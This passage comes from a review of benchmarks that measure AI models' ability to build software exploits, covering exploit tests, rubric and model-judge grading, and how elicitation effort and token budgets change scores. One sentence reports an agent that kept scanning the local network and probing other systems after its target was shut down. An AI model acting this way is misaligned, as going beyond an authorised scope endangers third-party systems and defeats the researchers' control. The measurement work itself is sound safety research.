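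For Firefox, a PoC had to crash the unpatched version but not the patched one, as in CyberGym. Claude Opus 4.5 turned 2 patches into PoCs, Opus 4.8 turned 11, and Mythos Preview turned 14. A Firefox exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the engine normally can't access, and again had to work only on the unpatched version. A Windows exploit had to give an ordinary user's program full control of the system.

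| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: PoCs (of 18) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crashes (of 21) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: working exploits | 0 | 8 |

Opus 4.8 produced about 80 percent as many PoCs as Mythos Preview in both tests, but only a quarter as many working exploits on Firefox and none on Windows. An evaluator who had only the crash results from the PoCs would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

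Opus 4.8 made some progress on Windows despite scoring zero. In several trials it built most of the components of an exploit but could not combine them.

Mythos Preview was also more reliable than Opus 4.8. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the Firefox proof-of-concept test 50 times for each of the 18 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, and Opus 4.8 did so on one. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in computing, or about $2,000 each.

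The Windows results are also a small check on expert ratings. Microsoft had labelled 14 of the 21 flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of those 14, and with 5 of the other 7. It built a full exploit for at least one flaw labelled "Exploitation Unlikely". Microsoft uses these labels to predict what attackers will do, so a laboratory exploit doesn't prove them wrong. But Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft calibrated them to human researchers.

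Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports an earlier test that started from 50 kinds of crash in Firefox 147, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4 percent of the 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 0.8 percent. With partial successes included, the figures were 84.0 and 15.2 percent. Mythos Preview's success rate was therefore about 90 times that of Opus 4.6 for complete exploits, but less than 6 times when partial ones count. Its 72.4 percent amounts to 181 successful attempts, but not 181 different exploits, because the model had five tries at each crash.

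### SCONE-bench

SCONE-bench measures how much simulated money a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and use it to steal the funds in a local copy. The score is the value of the stolen funds at the exchange rate on the day the real contract was robbed.

Cheng and colleagues used 12 smart contracts that thieves had exploited after the start of 2026. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took about $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Much of that gap came from contracts that few or no other models could exploit. Scoring by money makes the result depend heavily on a few valuable contracts, so a model that failed on one of them could fall far behind even if it exploited all the others.

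### Remembered exploits

Most of these flaws are public, and some have published exploits, so a model might have read the answer during training. Lee and Brumley say that ExploitBench rearranges memory between rounds, which stops a model from succeeding by pasting in addresses from a write-up. They saw models recalling general techniques, much as a human researcher would, rather than copying whole exploits, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

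I find this reply only partly convincing. Rearranging memory defeats a model that has only memorized addresses, but a well-written public exploit works out the addresses as it runs, so a model that had memorized the exploit would still pass. Better evidence is that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose public exploits were unreliable. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee and the original exploit's author had privately discussed the plan that Mythos Preview used, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

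Other tests avoid the problem by using recent flaws. Xiao and colleagues chose Windows flaws from January and February 2026, after the training data of all the models they tested ended. The security company Anyday gave GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, the patches and advisories for hundreds of flaws in browsers and operating systems. *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (Anyday Security, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the model's working exploits had no public counterpart to copy. The company's headline figure of more than 200 "exploited" flaws also includes flaws for which the model produced only a reproducible crash, not a working exploit.

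Even an exploit that the model remembers can be dangerous, since many victims run old software. But evaluators can learn little from it about what the model could do with a flaw that nobody has exploited before.

### Knowing that a flaw exists

ExploitBench gives the model the patch, and ExploitGym gives it an input that triggers the flaw. Either one reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. Real attackers often have this information too, since anyone targeting computers that lack the latest update can read the patch. Xiao and colleagues deliberately limited their models to what an attacker would have on the day the patch appeared. An attacker who wants to use an unknown flaw must first find it, and these tests leave out that step.

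BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports on a test that gives models no hints. Each model attacks 100 web applications and interfaces without seeing their source code, and the targets are private, so the model can't have trained on them. A target counts as solved only if the model proves all four stages of the attack. On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 of 100, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12.

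Sol scored 12 percent on BB Arena, although OpenAI had called it competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The lack of hints may explain some of the difference, but so could the different skills that web applications and browser engines require, and a safeguard that blocks attacks would also lower a score. BB Arena's results still show that success with a known flaw in one kind of software is a weak guide to unaided success in another.

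The hints don't make the remaining work easy. In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 received a five-line input that crashed a special debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error message in the normal version. The model still turned the flaw into a working exploit. In the runs where models abandoned the assigned flaw for another, they found the second one without being told about it, although they had the source code.

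### Switched-off defences

Software and operating systems have general protections that make flaws harder to exploit, for example by placing code at unpredictable addresses. ExploitGym's main results come from tests with these protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then switched them on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Solved with defences off | Still solved with defences on |
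|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| The other four models | 38 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, so a count taken without them greatly overstates how many flaws a model could exploit on a well-configured computer. They also changed how the models compared. They stopped all 15 of Opus 4.6's exploits, while 29 percent of Mythos Preview's still worked. On the Linux kernel, 8 of GPT-5.5's 22 exploits still worked, compared with 3 of Mythos Preview's 12, which is the reverse of their overall ranking.

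With V8's normal defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 44 percent of the V8 flaws in the baseline variant of ExploitBench, but only 17 of 185 (9 percent) in ExploitGym. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. ExploitBench provides the patch and allows three runs, while ExploitGym withholds the patch and allows one. ExploitGym also includes many flaws found by automated tools, some of which may be unexploitable. The model has no single success rate against V8, because the rate depends on the set of flaws and the test conditions.

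A test can also leave out defences because it covers only part of a product. Xiao and colleagues attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine as a separate program. An attacker targeting the full browser would normally have to get past another sandbox before controlling the computer. Lee and Brumley warn against reading ExploitBench scores as a rate of successful attacks, since a real attacker also has to avoid detection and work without knowing exactly which version the victim runs.

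### Developers who test their own models

Anthropic itself ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench, then sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. It also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions on ExploitGym, whereas Cheng and colleagues write that all models there had identical prompts. The extra file can't have made failed exploits count as successes, but it may have contributed to the model's lead over GPT-5.5.

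A developer's involvement generally does the most damage to comparisons between models. If an exploit exists, someone else can rerun it, so a false claim of success is fairly easy to expose. A comparison is much easier to distort, even unintentionally, because the developer knows how to get the best from its own model. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, since a dramatic result advertises its model's ability but may also justify restrictions that drive customers away.

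Evaluators outside the company have found similar strength in Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Lee (2026) at Epoch AI ran an outside counterpart to the patch tests, described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, by giving GLM 5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

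## Tests that grade AI models against a rubric

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could break into ten practice machines. In preliminary testing, no model took full control of any machine, so counting only full successes would have given every model a zero. The researchers instead gave credit for each stage of the break-in that a model completed. In the main test, the average scores of ten models ranged from 5 to 35 percent.

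Cybersecurity evaluators use several kinds of rubric, including partial credit. With each kind, they must infer what they want to know from what they observed.

| Kind of rubric | What the testers observe | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model gives the right answer. | It could use that knowledge in an attack. |
| Marks from a judge | A person or another model thinks the work meets the criteria. | The work really is that good, or that dangerous. |
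| Partial credit | The model completed some stages of an attack. | It is close to completing the whole attack. |
| Difficulty ratings | The model solved tasks that experts consider hard. | It has the skill of a person who could solve them. |

Evaluators accept this extra inference partly because a demonstration can be slow, expensive or unsafe, while a written exam avoids the safety risks. A realistic test of whether a model can trick employees into giving up their passwords would involve deceiving real people. Even a test on practice machines can go wrong. In one of Al-Kaswan and colleagues' runs, the model kept going after the target machine was shut down, scanning the local network and probing other systems until the researchers noticed.

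### Knowledge questions

The first cyber tests for AI models used multiple-choice questions, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Later tests used tasks from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which players solve security puzzles to retrieve a hidden flag.

Models tend to do much better on questions about security than on contest puzzles. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) turned the technical knowledge behind past contests into 3,992 questions, half of them multiple-choice and half open-ended. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 88 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and did substantially worse on the open-ended ones. It solved only 19.5 percent of contest tasks. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches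 and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models scored about 70 percent on security knowledge but succeeded only 20 to 40 percent of the time in contests where they had to attack and defend at once.

These gaps show that knowledge is not enough for a successful attack. But the tests differ in difficulty, so average scores can be far apart even if knowledge and hands-on success are related. In a driving class that averages 90 percent on theory and 40 percent on the road, the same students could do best on both. To find out whether knowledge scores predict hands-on success, researchers would have to compare the rankings of many models on both tests.

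A knowledge test can't rank models once they all score near the top. *CyberCertBench* (2026) notes that this has happened to many security question sets. In a small trial in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, each scored at least 98.7 percent on 75 public cybersecurity questions. If a model that old can pass, a pass is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A failure would be more informative, because a model that doesn't know the basics is unlikely to build an exploit.

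More detailed question sets can at least suggest where a model's practical weaknesses are. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) divided the field into 345 points of knowledge and found that models met or approached the expected expert level on 276 of them. On 29 of the others, no model reached 80 percent accuracy, and 24 of those 29 concerned using tools and commands.

### Partial credit for unfinished attacks

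Al-Kaswan and colleagues divided a published solution for each practice machine into stages, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining initial access. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35 percent of the stages on average. The next four models completed 20 to 22 percent, and the weakest completed 5 percent.

Partial credit can show that a model is improving before the model completes any attacks. In a hypothetical example, an attack has ten equally hard steps, and a model stops at the first step it fails.

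| Chance of completing each step | Average share of steps completed | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 23% | 3% |
| 80% | 36% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

Evaluators who gave each model ten attempts would probably see no complete attack from either the 50 percent model or the 70 percent model, although the 70 percent model gets more than twice as far. Raising the success rate per step from 70 to 90 percent makes a complete attack more than ten times as likely. Evaluators who tracked only complete attacks would have little warning of that increase.

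The warning is much less reliable if the last steps are harder than the first. In ExploitBench, where software checks each tier automatically, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the vulnerable code for 40 of 41 flaws but never gained control of the program. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 actions, then tended to get lost, repeating failed commands or starting again. Some models got into an ordinary user's account and looked for the flag without trying to become administrator. A score of 35 percent therefore doesn't mean a model is a third of the way to taking over the machine.

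A checklist can also fail to credit progress made by an unexpected route. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such cases, but they had chosen machines with a single path to the solution. On a real network, a model could skip most of the listed stages and still break in. Evaluators can guard against this by recording complete break-ins separately from the partial score.

Grading how a model reached its result can also show that a success is misleading. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) separates flags that models recovered through a genuine attack from those they recovered through a shortcut. In one set of contest tasks, InterCode, the typical model recovered the flag in 79 percent of runs, but only 64 percent of its recoveries were genuine. In another, CTFTiny, both figures were 86 percent. A shortcut that depends on a puzzle's design may not exist in real software, so the InterCode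 flags are weaker evidence that a model can attack real software.

### How often model judges agree with experts

Grading an attempt against a rubric requires reading the record of the attempt and deciding which criteria it met. In Al-Kaswan and colleagues' study, human raters often needed several hours to grade each of their first runs, and less than an hour once they knew the machines. A model can grade a run in minutes, so evaluators increasingly use one as the judge.

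Model judges have been most accurate when the evidence was specific. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests whether models can produce proofs of concept against browser engines and the Linux kernel, and uses another model to judge the resulting crash reports. Across all runs, the judge recognised 451 of 464 real successes and wrongly accepted four failures. It made no mistakes on the browser engines, where the reports gave the exact file and line of the crash.

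The judge also did better than a strict automatic rule. In one run with 106 real successes, the judge found 99 and the rule found 50. The judge accepted three false successes and the rule accepted two. An automatic check may therefore miss more real successes than a model judge if its conditions are too narrow.

Two other studies found similarly close agreement:

- *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) had a model decide whether reported findings matched known vulnerabilities. It agreed with two doctoral students in security on 48 of 50 findings, and both of its errors were rejections of valid ones.
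- *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well models respond to a break-in. It averages the marks of three judges from different developers, because a single judge may favour long or neatly structured answers. On 98 percent of the 60 checkpoints in a comparison with one human expert, the scores differed by at most one point, and the models were slightly stricter.

Agreement was lower when the judge had to interpret a long record. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their human raters averaged 0.78 with each other. The model judges worked from summaries that another model had written, and the best combination of models reached 0.72 with the humans. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa was negative for all four judges, probably because the summaries had lost or distorted the technical evidence.

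*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models grade the conduct of an attack as well as its result. It broke the task of taking over a practice Windows network into yes-or-no requirements covering the goal, stealth, thoroughness and staying within the agreed limits. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with human experts on 85 percent of the requirements. Grading one run cost about $9 with that model and 82 cents with a cheaper one that was 76 percent accurate. A human expert would have cost roughly $94.

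The judges' accuracy varied by skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on F1, a measure of accuracy, when judging whether the attack met its objectives, but only 0.50 when judging whether it was stealthy, close to the 0.49 average for random answers in this study. GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 on stealth. An evaluator could therefore choose a judge with a good overall score that was poor at grading the skill they cared about.

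Some judges had trouble confirming that something had not happened, a difficulty Patel also described in security laboratories. One requirement was that the attacking model leave a particular account alone. Several open-model judges marked it as met after reading a handful of the attacker's actions and seeing no mention of the account, though they had more than a hundred actions left to read. Other judges misunderstood a security term or invented extra requirements. More precise wording fixed some of these errors. Asking the same judge several times probably wouldn't fix them, because its answers hardly changed across five gradings. The study's figures are rough because it covered only three runs, all by the same attacking model.

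Models do worse still when they have to rate a flaw from little evidence. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, asked models to predict CVSS scores from code snippets of at most 300 characters. The most reliable small open model had a mean squared error of about 7, or a typical error of 2.6 points on the ten-point scale. GPT-4o mini did substantially better. Most of the models dated from 2023 or 2024. Human assessors also disagree about CVSS answers, so a perfect match isn't a realistic target.

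### Judge panels and the distance to real harm

FUSE, from Jin and colleagues, grades how much a chatbot could help a non-expert do harm. It separately scores the model's knowledge, how well it resists repeated pressure to help, and how dangerous its answers are when it complies. The full study tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics.

The main judge was GPT-4o mini. Three experts in chemical and biological safety also graded 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers it had scored. The judge put them in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for danger, where 1 would be identical order. But on a 100-point scale, it rated resistance 23.8 points above the experts' average and danger 18.4 points above.

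On resistance, this error made the models look safer than the experts thought they were. The median gap was 46 points on conversations that most of the experts called unsafe, compared with 3.5 on those they called safe. Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct an error that varies this much, so Jin and colleagues use the judge to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. A developer who needs to know whether a model exceeds a fixed danger threshold can't rely on the ranking alone.

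Using several judges can reduce some biases, such as a judge's favouritism towards models from its own family. Jin and colleagues had judges from five other model families rescore a sample, and found that GPT-4o mini, the main judge, rated the danger of answers from other GPT models 7.9 points above the panel's average. For other developers' models, the difference was between 1.4 and 2.6 points. But a panel can't remove an error that all the judges share. GPT-4o mini scored answers at most about 8 points above the panel but 18 above the experts, so the panel's scores were probably also well above the experts'. This comparison is rough because the samples were different.

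Jin and colleagues distinguish a dangerous capability from realised harm, which also depends on users' intentions, where they use the model and whether a filter blocks its output. Claude Opus 4, as a customer would use it, scored 89.9 for resistance, but in 68 percent of its turns the user received an empty reply, probably because a filter had intervened. In conversations with no empty replies, it scored 69.4. This is closer to what someone might face without the filter, though the conversations that got past the filter may not be typical.

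FUSE also calculates "expected harm" by multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by the average danger of those answers. The result is in rubric points per request and doesn't estimate how many people would get hurt. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every request and scored 69.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 10.5 percent unanswered but scored 69.0 because its answers were more dangerous on average. Two models with the same score may therefore need different safeguards.

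The cyber part of FUSE is much smaller. It covers three older models and 16 scenarios, and includes no comparison with cybersecurity experts. Jin and colleagues call it a limited feasibility check, so their measurements of the judge's errors may not apply to cyberattacks.

### Rating the difficulty of a task

A list of solved tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult they were. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* presents a difficulty scale from 0 to 10 for challenges that require finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An expert who knows the solution rates the difficulty of reading the code, finding the flaw and building the exploit, along with the specialist knowledge required. A formula combines these ratings into a score close to the rating for the hardest part. Irregular wants to be able to say that a model consistently solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and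 can't solve level 7.

The scale rates a complete challenge, and the same flaw can be part of an easy challenge or a hard one. Irregular gives the example of Heartbleed, which has no rating by itself because the difficulty depends on the target, the attacker's goal and the information available. The scale also cannot rate a challenge whose solution is still unknown, so it does not cover the search for new vulnerabilities.

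To check the scale, Irregular rated 16 challenges from a 2023 contest in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The ratings accounted for 83 percent of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72 percent of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it, both on logarithmic scales. That is a strong fit for ratings that don't require a contest, but 16 challenges is a small sample. The players were also human, and Irregular acknowledges that the challenges people find hard may not be the ones models find hard. If so, "level 7" would no longer describe a model's skill.

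Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the scale to whole operations, including reconnaissance, deceiving people and avoiding detection. For each step, experts rate several capabilities, written here as *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and combine them:

Step score = ln(e^*c*₁ + … + e^*c*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

A step's score depends mostly on the hardest capability it requires. For example, a step that needs exploit development at 3.0 and stealth at 1.9 scores 3.2. The same formula combines the step scores into a scenario score, and the difficulty of planning the whole operation can raise that score by as much as two points.

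Under Irregular's formula, many easy steps can add up to a harder rating. In its worked example, based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, no step scores above 3.4 ("easy"), but the whole operation scores 5.4 ("medium"). The size of this effect depends on how much extra difficulty each point represents. Ten steps at 3.0 give 5.3 under Irregular's formula, before counting planning. If each point instead meant a tenfold increase in difficulty, the equivalent formula would give only 4.0. Irregular also reports the individual step scores, so readers can see how hard each step is without relying on the total.

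### FORGE and its four levels of exploitation

A rubric can also grade real exploit attempts. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) used one on attempts to exploit 603 CVEs in open-source software, to record how far each attempt got and not only whether it succeeded. It then compared the results with the flaws' CVSS and EPSS scores.

Old software is often hard to get running, so FORGE generates a small web application that contains the actual vulnerable package. One AI model tries to exploit it, and a different one, GPT-5 Mini, judges the result using the outputs of the attacker's tools, the application's code and the state of the server. It ignores the attacking model's claims of success. The judge can't award level 3 for certain kinds of flaw that don't normally allow a complete takeover.

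| Result | CVEs (of 603) |
|---|---|
| FORGE failed to build or run the application | 179 |
| Level 0: no evidence of exploitation | 15 |
| Level 1: the attempt triggered the flaw | 81 |
| Level 2: the attacker achieved something significant, such as stealing data | 295 |
| Level 3: full compromise | 33 |

FORGE reached at least level 1 with 409 flaws, or 67.8 percent, at an average cost of $1.50 per CVE. A pass-or-fail test that counted any of these levels as success would not have distinguished the 81 flaws at level 1 from the 33 at level 3. FORGE also wrote attack signatures from the recorded attempts. Signatures based on attempts that reached level 2 or 3 drew more useful detail from each recorded event, although the difference was significant only after Shaikh adjusted for the number of events.

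The success rate varied little with the flaw's EPSS estimate. It was 68.6 percent for estimates below 0.001, 68.0 and 67.7 percent in the next two bands, and 62.5 percent for estimates of at least 0.1. It also varied little across CVSS severity bands. Shaikh concludes that these scores don't predict how far exploitation can go once the conditions for it are in place, and that the levels measure an independent property.

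The results are much weaker evidence for that conclusion than the number of CVEs suggests. FORGE reached at least level 1 in 96.5 percent of the applications it managed to run. Of its 194 failures, 179 happened before the attack began. Only 15 attacks failed, so there was little variation in attack outcomes for CVSS or EPSS to predict. The flat success rate of 68 percent therefore mostly shows that success in building a test application doesn't depend on either score, and there is no reason why it should. Building success did depend on the programming language, with failure rates of 74 percent for Rust and 6 percent for PHP.

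The set-up also removed many of the things that make some flaws harder to exploit than others. FORGE designed the applications to be exploitable, with visible error messages, data worth stealing, no sandbox around the code and none of the usual defences of a production system. Shaikh also excluded 37 memory-corruption flaws in C and C++, the kind for which ExploitBench and ExploitGym found large differences in how far models got. Shaikh acknowledges that the levels reflect favourable conditions and that the flat profile may be partly due to the choice of dataset.

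Only 32 of the 603 flaws in the sample had a high EPSS estimate (0.1 or more), and FORGE succeeded with 20 of them. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 77 percent. A better test would use flaws with a wide range of scores in their original software and would exclude build failures from the calculation.

EPSS forecasts whether anyone will try to exploit a flaw, so even a perfectly flat result would not contradict it. Attackers may ignore an easily exploited package because few people use it. FORGE exploited 389 flaws with estimates below 0.1, so a low estimate does not guarantee that a flaw is technically hard to exploit.

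An earlier system, CVE-GENIE, had tried to exploit the same flaws in the original projects, with a captured flag as proof of success. FORGE reached level 1 with 72 percent of the flaws that CVE-GENIE had exploited and 63 percent of those it hadn't. The two systems disagreed on 271 of the 603 flaws. Many of these disagreements probably come from software that one of the systems couldn't get running, so failure by either one is poor evidence that a flaw can't be exploited.

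Shaikh audited the judge on 91 results from levels 1 to 3. The audit found 84 valid (92.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 84.8 to 96.9 percent), six borderline and one likely false positive, at level 3. It applied written rules to the tool outputs and the judge's own summary, so it was less independent than a fresh reading by experts. It also left out level 0, so it couldn't detect successes that the judge had missed. At most 15 such errors were possible among the applications that ran, and all 15 together would raise the overall success rate only from 67.8 to 70.3 percent.

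## How results change with elicitation effort

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included exploiting memory errors in small programs. No model did well, and Meta's researchers concluded that AI models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. That June, two researchers at Google gave one of the same models better tools and more attempts, and its score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the maximum.

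The model was the same, but Google's researchers had put more effort into elicitation. Experiments that vary this effort give some idea of how often a weak test misses a capability.

### Project Naptime

Meta's test gave the model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would make it fail. The model had to reply with only that input, so it couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically difficult because human researchers test and revise their guesses.

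Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps. It checked each answer automatically and let the model start afresh up to 20 times. These were GPT-4 Turbo's scores:

| Set-up | Buffer overflow tests | Advanced memory corruption tests |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with better crash detection) |
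| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |

On the buffer overflow tests, one attempt with tools scored far higher than 20 without them. All the successes without tools were partial, with the model getting half marks for an input of about the right length. On the memory corruption tests, tools helped little in a single attempt, and most of the gain came from combining them with retries.

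Some of the memory corruption programs had an unintended flaw that made them easy to crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, still well above the 0.32 it got from 20 attempts with Meta's prompt.

On the buffer overflow tests, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the tools, scoring 0.21 with them and 0.19 without. Gemini 1.5 Flash also seemed incapable at first, scoring 0.26, but the prompt had not said that the task was to exploit a vulnerability. Adding one sentence that said so raised its score to 0.72.

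Glazunov and Brand thought that substantial progress was still needed before such tools would matter to the daily work of security researchers, and they did not conclude that the models were dangerous. Willison (2024) reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that by November 2024 Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, in time for it to be fixed before the affected version came out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, to reveal more cyber capability in other models than pre-release tests had measured.

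### A 32-step attack at growing budgets

Testers can also let a model work for longer. They usually measure the length of a run in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Models were given up to 100 million tokens per run.

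In April 2026, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came second with 16 steps and no takeover. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no takeovers.

The results for older models are less certain at the largest budgets. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 up to 100 million. With no takeovers in 5 independent runs, the 95 percent upper bound on a model's success rate is 45 percent. For Opus 4.6, which had 10 full runs, the upper bound is still 26 percent.

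The models were still making progress when they ran out of tokens. If a model's score is still rising at the largest token budget tested, that score is only a lower bound on what the model could achieve in the same set-up with more tokens. Newer models also tend to gain more from extra tokens, so two models that score similarly with a small budget may score very differently with a large one.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked whether models' scores were still rising with more tokens. They compared each model's score at the full budget with its score at half, and counted the curve as flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still rising. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had flattened at a low score, and a newer version of Mythos Preview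 had flattened near the top. On a separate set of 71 contest tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

A flat curve does not prove that a model has reached its limit, because the curve might rise again with different tools. McFadyen and colleagues used a single, simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

The extra testing is not always expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, and a maximum below $60. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before. Most of the expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

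AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for one of its main measures, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it completes 80 percent of the time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the limit understates what models can do. But the limit keeps results comparable from year to year, and without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

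The token limit greatly affects the estimated time horizon. For the best models in July 2026, AISI estimated a horizon of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is probably rougher, because the longest task in the suite two months earlier was 12 hours. The estimated trend over the previous year was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. A small fixed budget can therefore make each model look weaker and progress look slower than it is.

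### Crowdsourced elicitation

A single team of testers may overlook a good way to use a model, no matter how much it spends. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tried opening this search to anyone. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests from March 2025 in which outside teams entered their own AI agents against human players.

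The first contest had 20 challenges, 403 registered teams and $7,500 in prizes for the AI track. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its own earlier agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19. Developers had spent about 500 hours on one of those four and 17 hours on another. A third was Anthropic's ordinary Claude Code with a prompt about hacking contests. The extra labour made no visible difference, but an agent that solved 19 challenges could have improved by only one.

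In the second, harder contest, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed its set-up to handle. An evaluator who saw only Palisade's score might have mistaken a limitation of the set-up for a limitation of the model. Teams could use different models, however, so effort may not explain the whole gap.

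Petrov and Volkov also cite a cleaner comparison on InterCode-CTF, a set of contest tasks written for high-school students. Earlier researchers had reported success rates of up to 40 percent with GPT-4o. A Palisade team reached 92 percent with the same model after five weeks of work.

Crowdsourcing depends on the right people taking part. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI hacking tools to the first contest. None accepted, although one company it had not invited asked to join. Companies with the best methods may have little reason to show them in public.

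### What $36 of computing can add

Even an attacker with no outside help can improve an agent cheaply. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) starts with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model that anyone can download. On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, the model succeeded in 58 percent of single attempts.

The researchers tried five ways to improve the agent: giving it more attempts, allowing more steps per attempt, having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, training it on 33 of its own successful runs, and having it redesign its own workflow. They allowed no advice from experts or stronger models. With eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, the best approach raised performance by more than 40 percent relative to the starting point, to at least 81 percent.

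Much of this gain comes from repeated attempts. If every task had a 58 percent chance of success, one independent retry would raise the success rate to 82 percent. Plain retries help less than that in practice because some tasks are harder than others. Having the model rewrite its instructions between attempts worked better than plain retries. The model trained for longer produced less varied solutions, which reduced the benefit of many attempts.

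But attackers can't always retry. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that react, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. Against the second kind, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more resources for a smaller gain. A score based on many attempts is therefore a better measure of an agent's ability to build an exploit in private than of its ability to break into a monitored network.

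Published scores are often based on different numbers of attempts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI counts an internal cyber range as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, while AISI's figures are averages over single attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that completes an attack one time in ten would pass a 16-attempt test about 81 percent of the time.

### Time limits and scaffolds in ExploitGym

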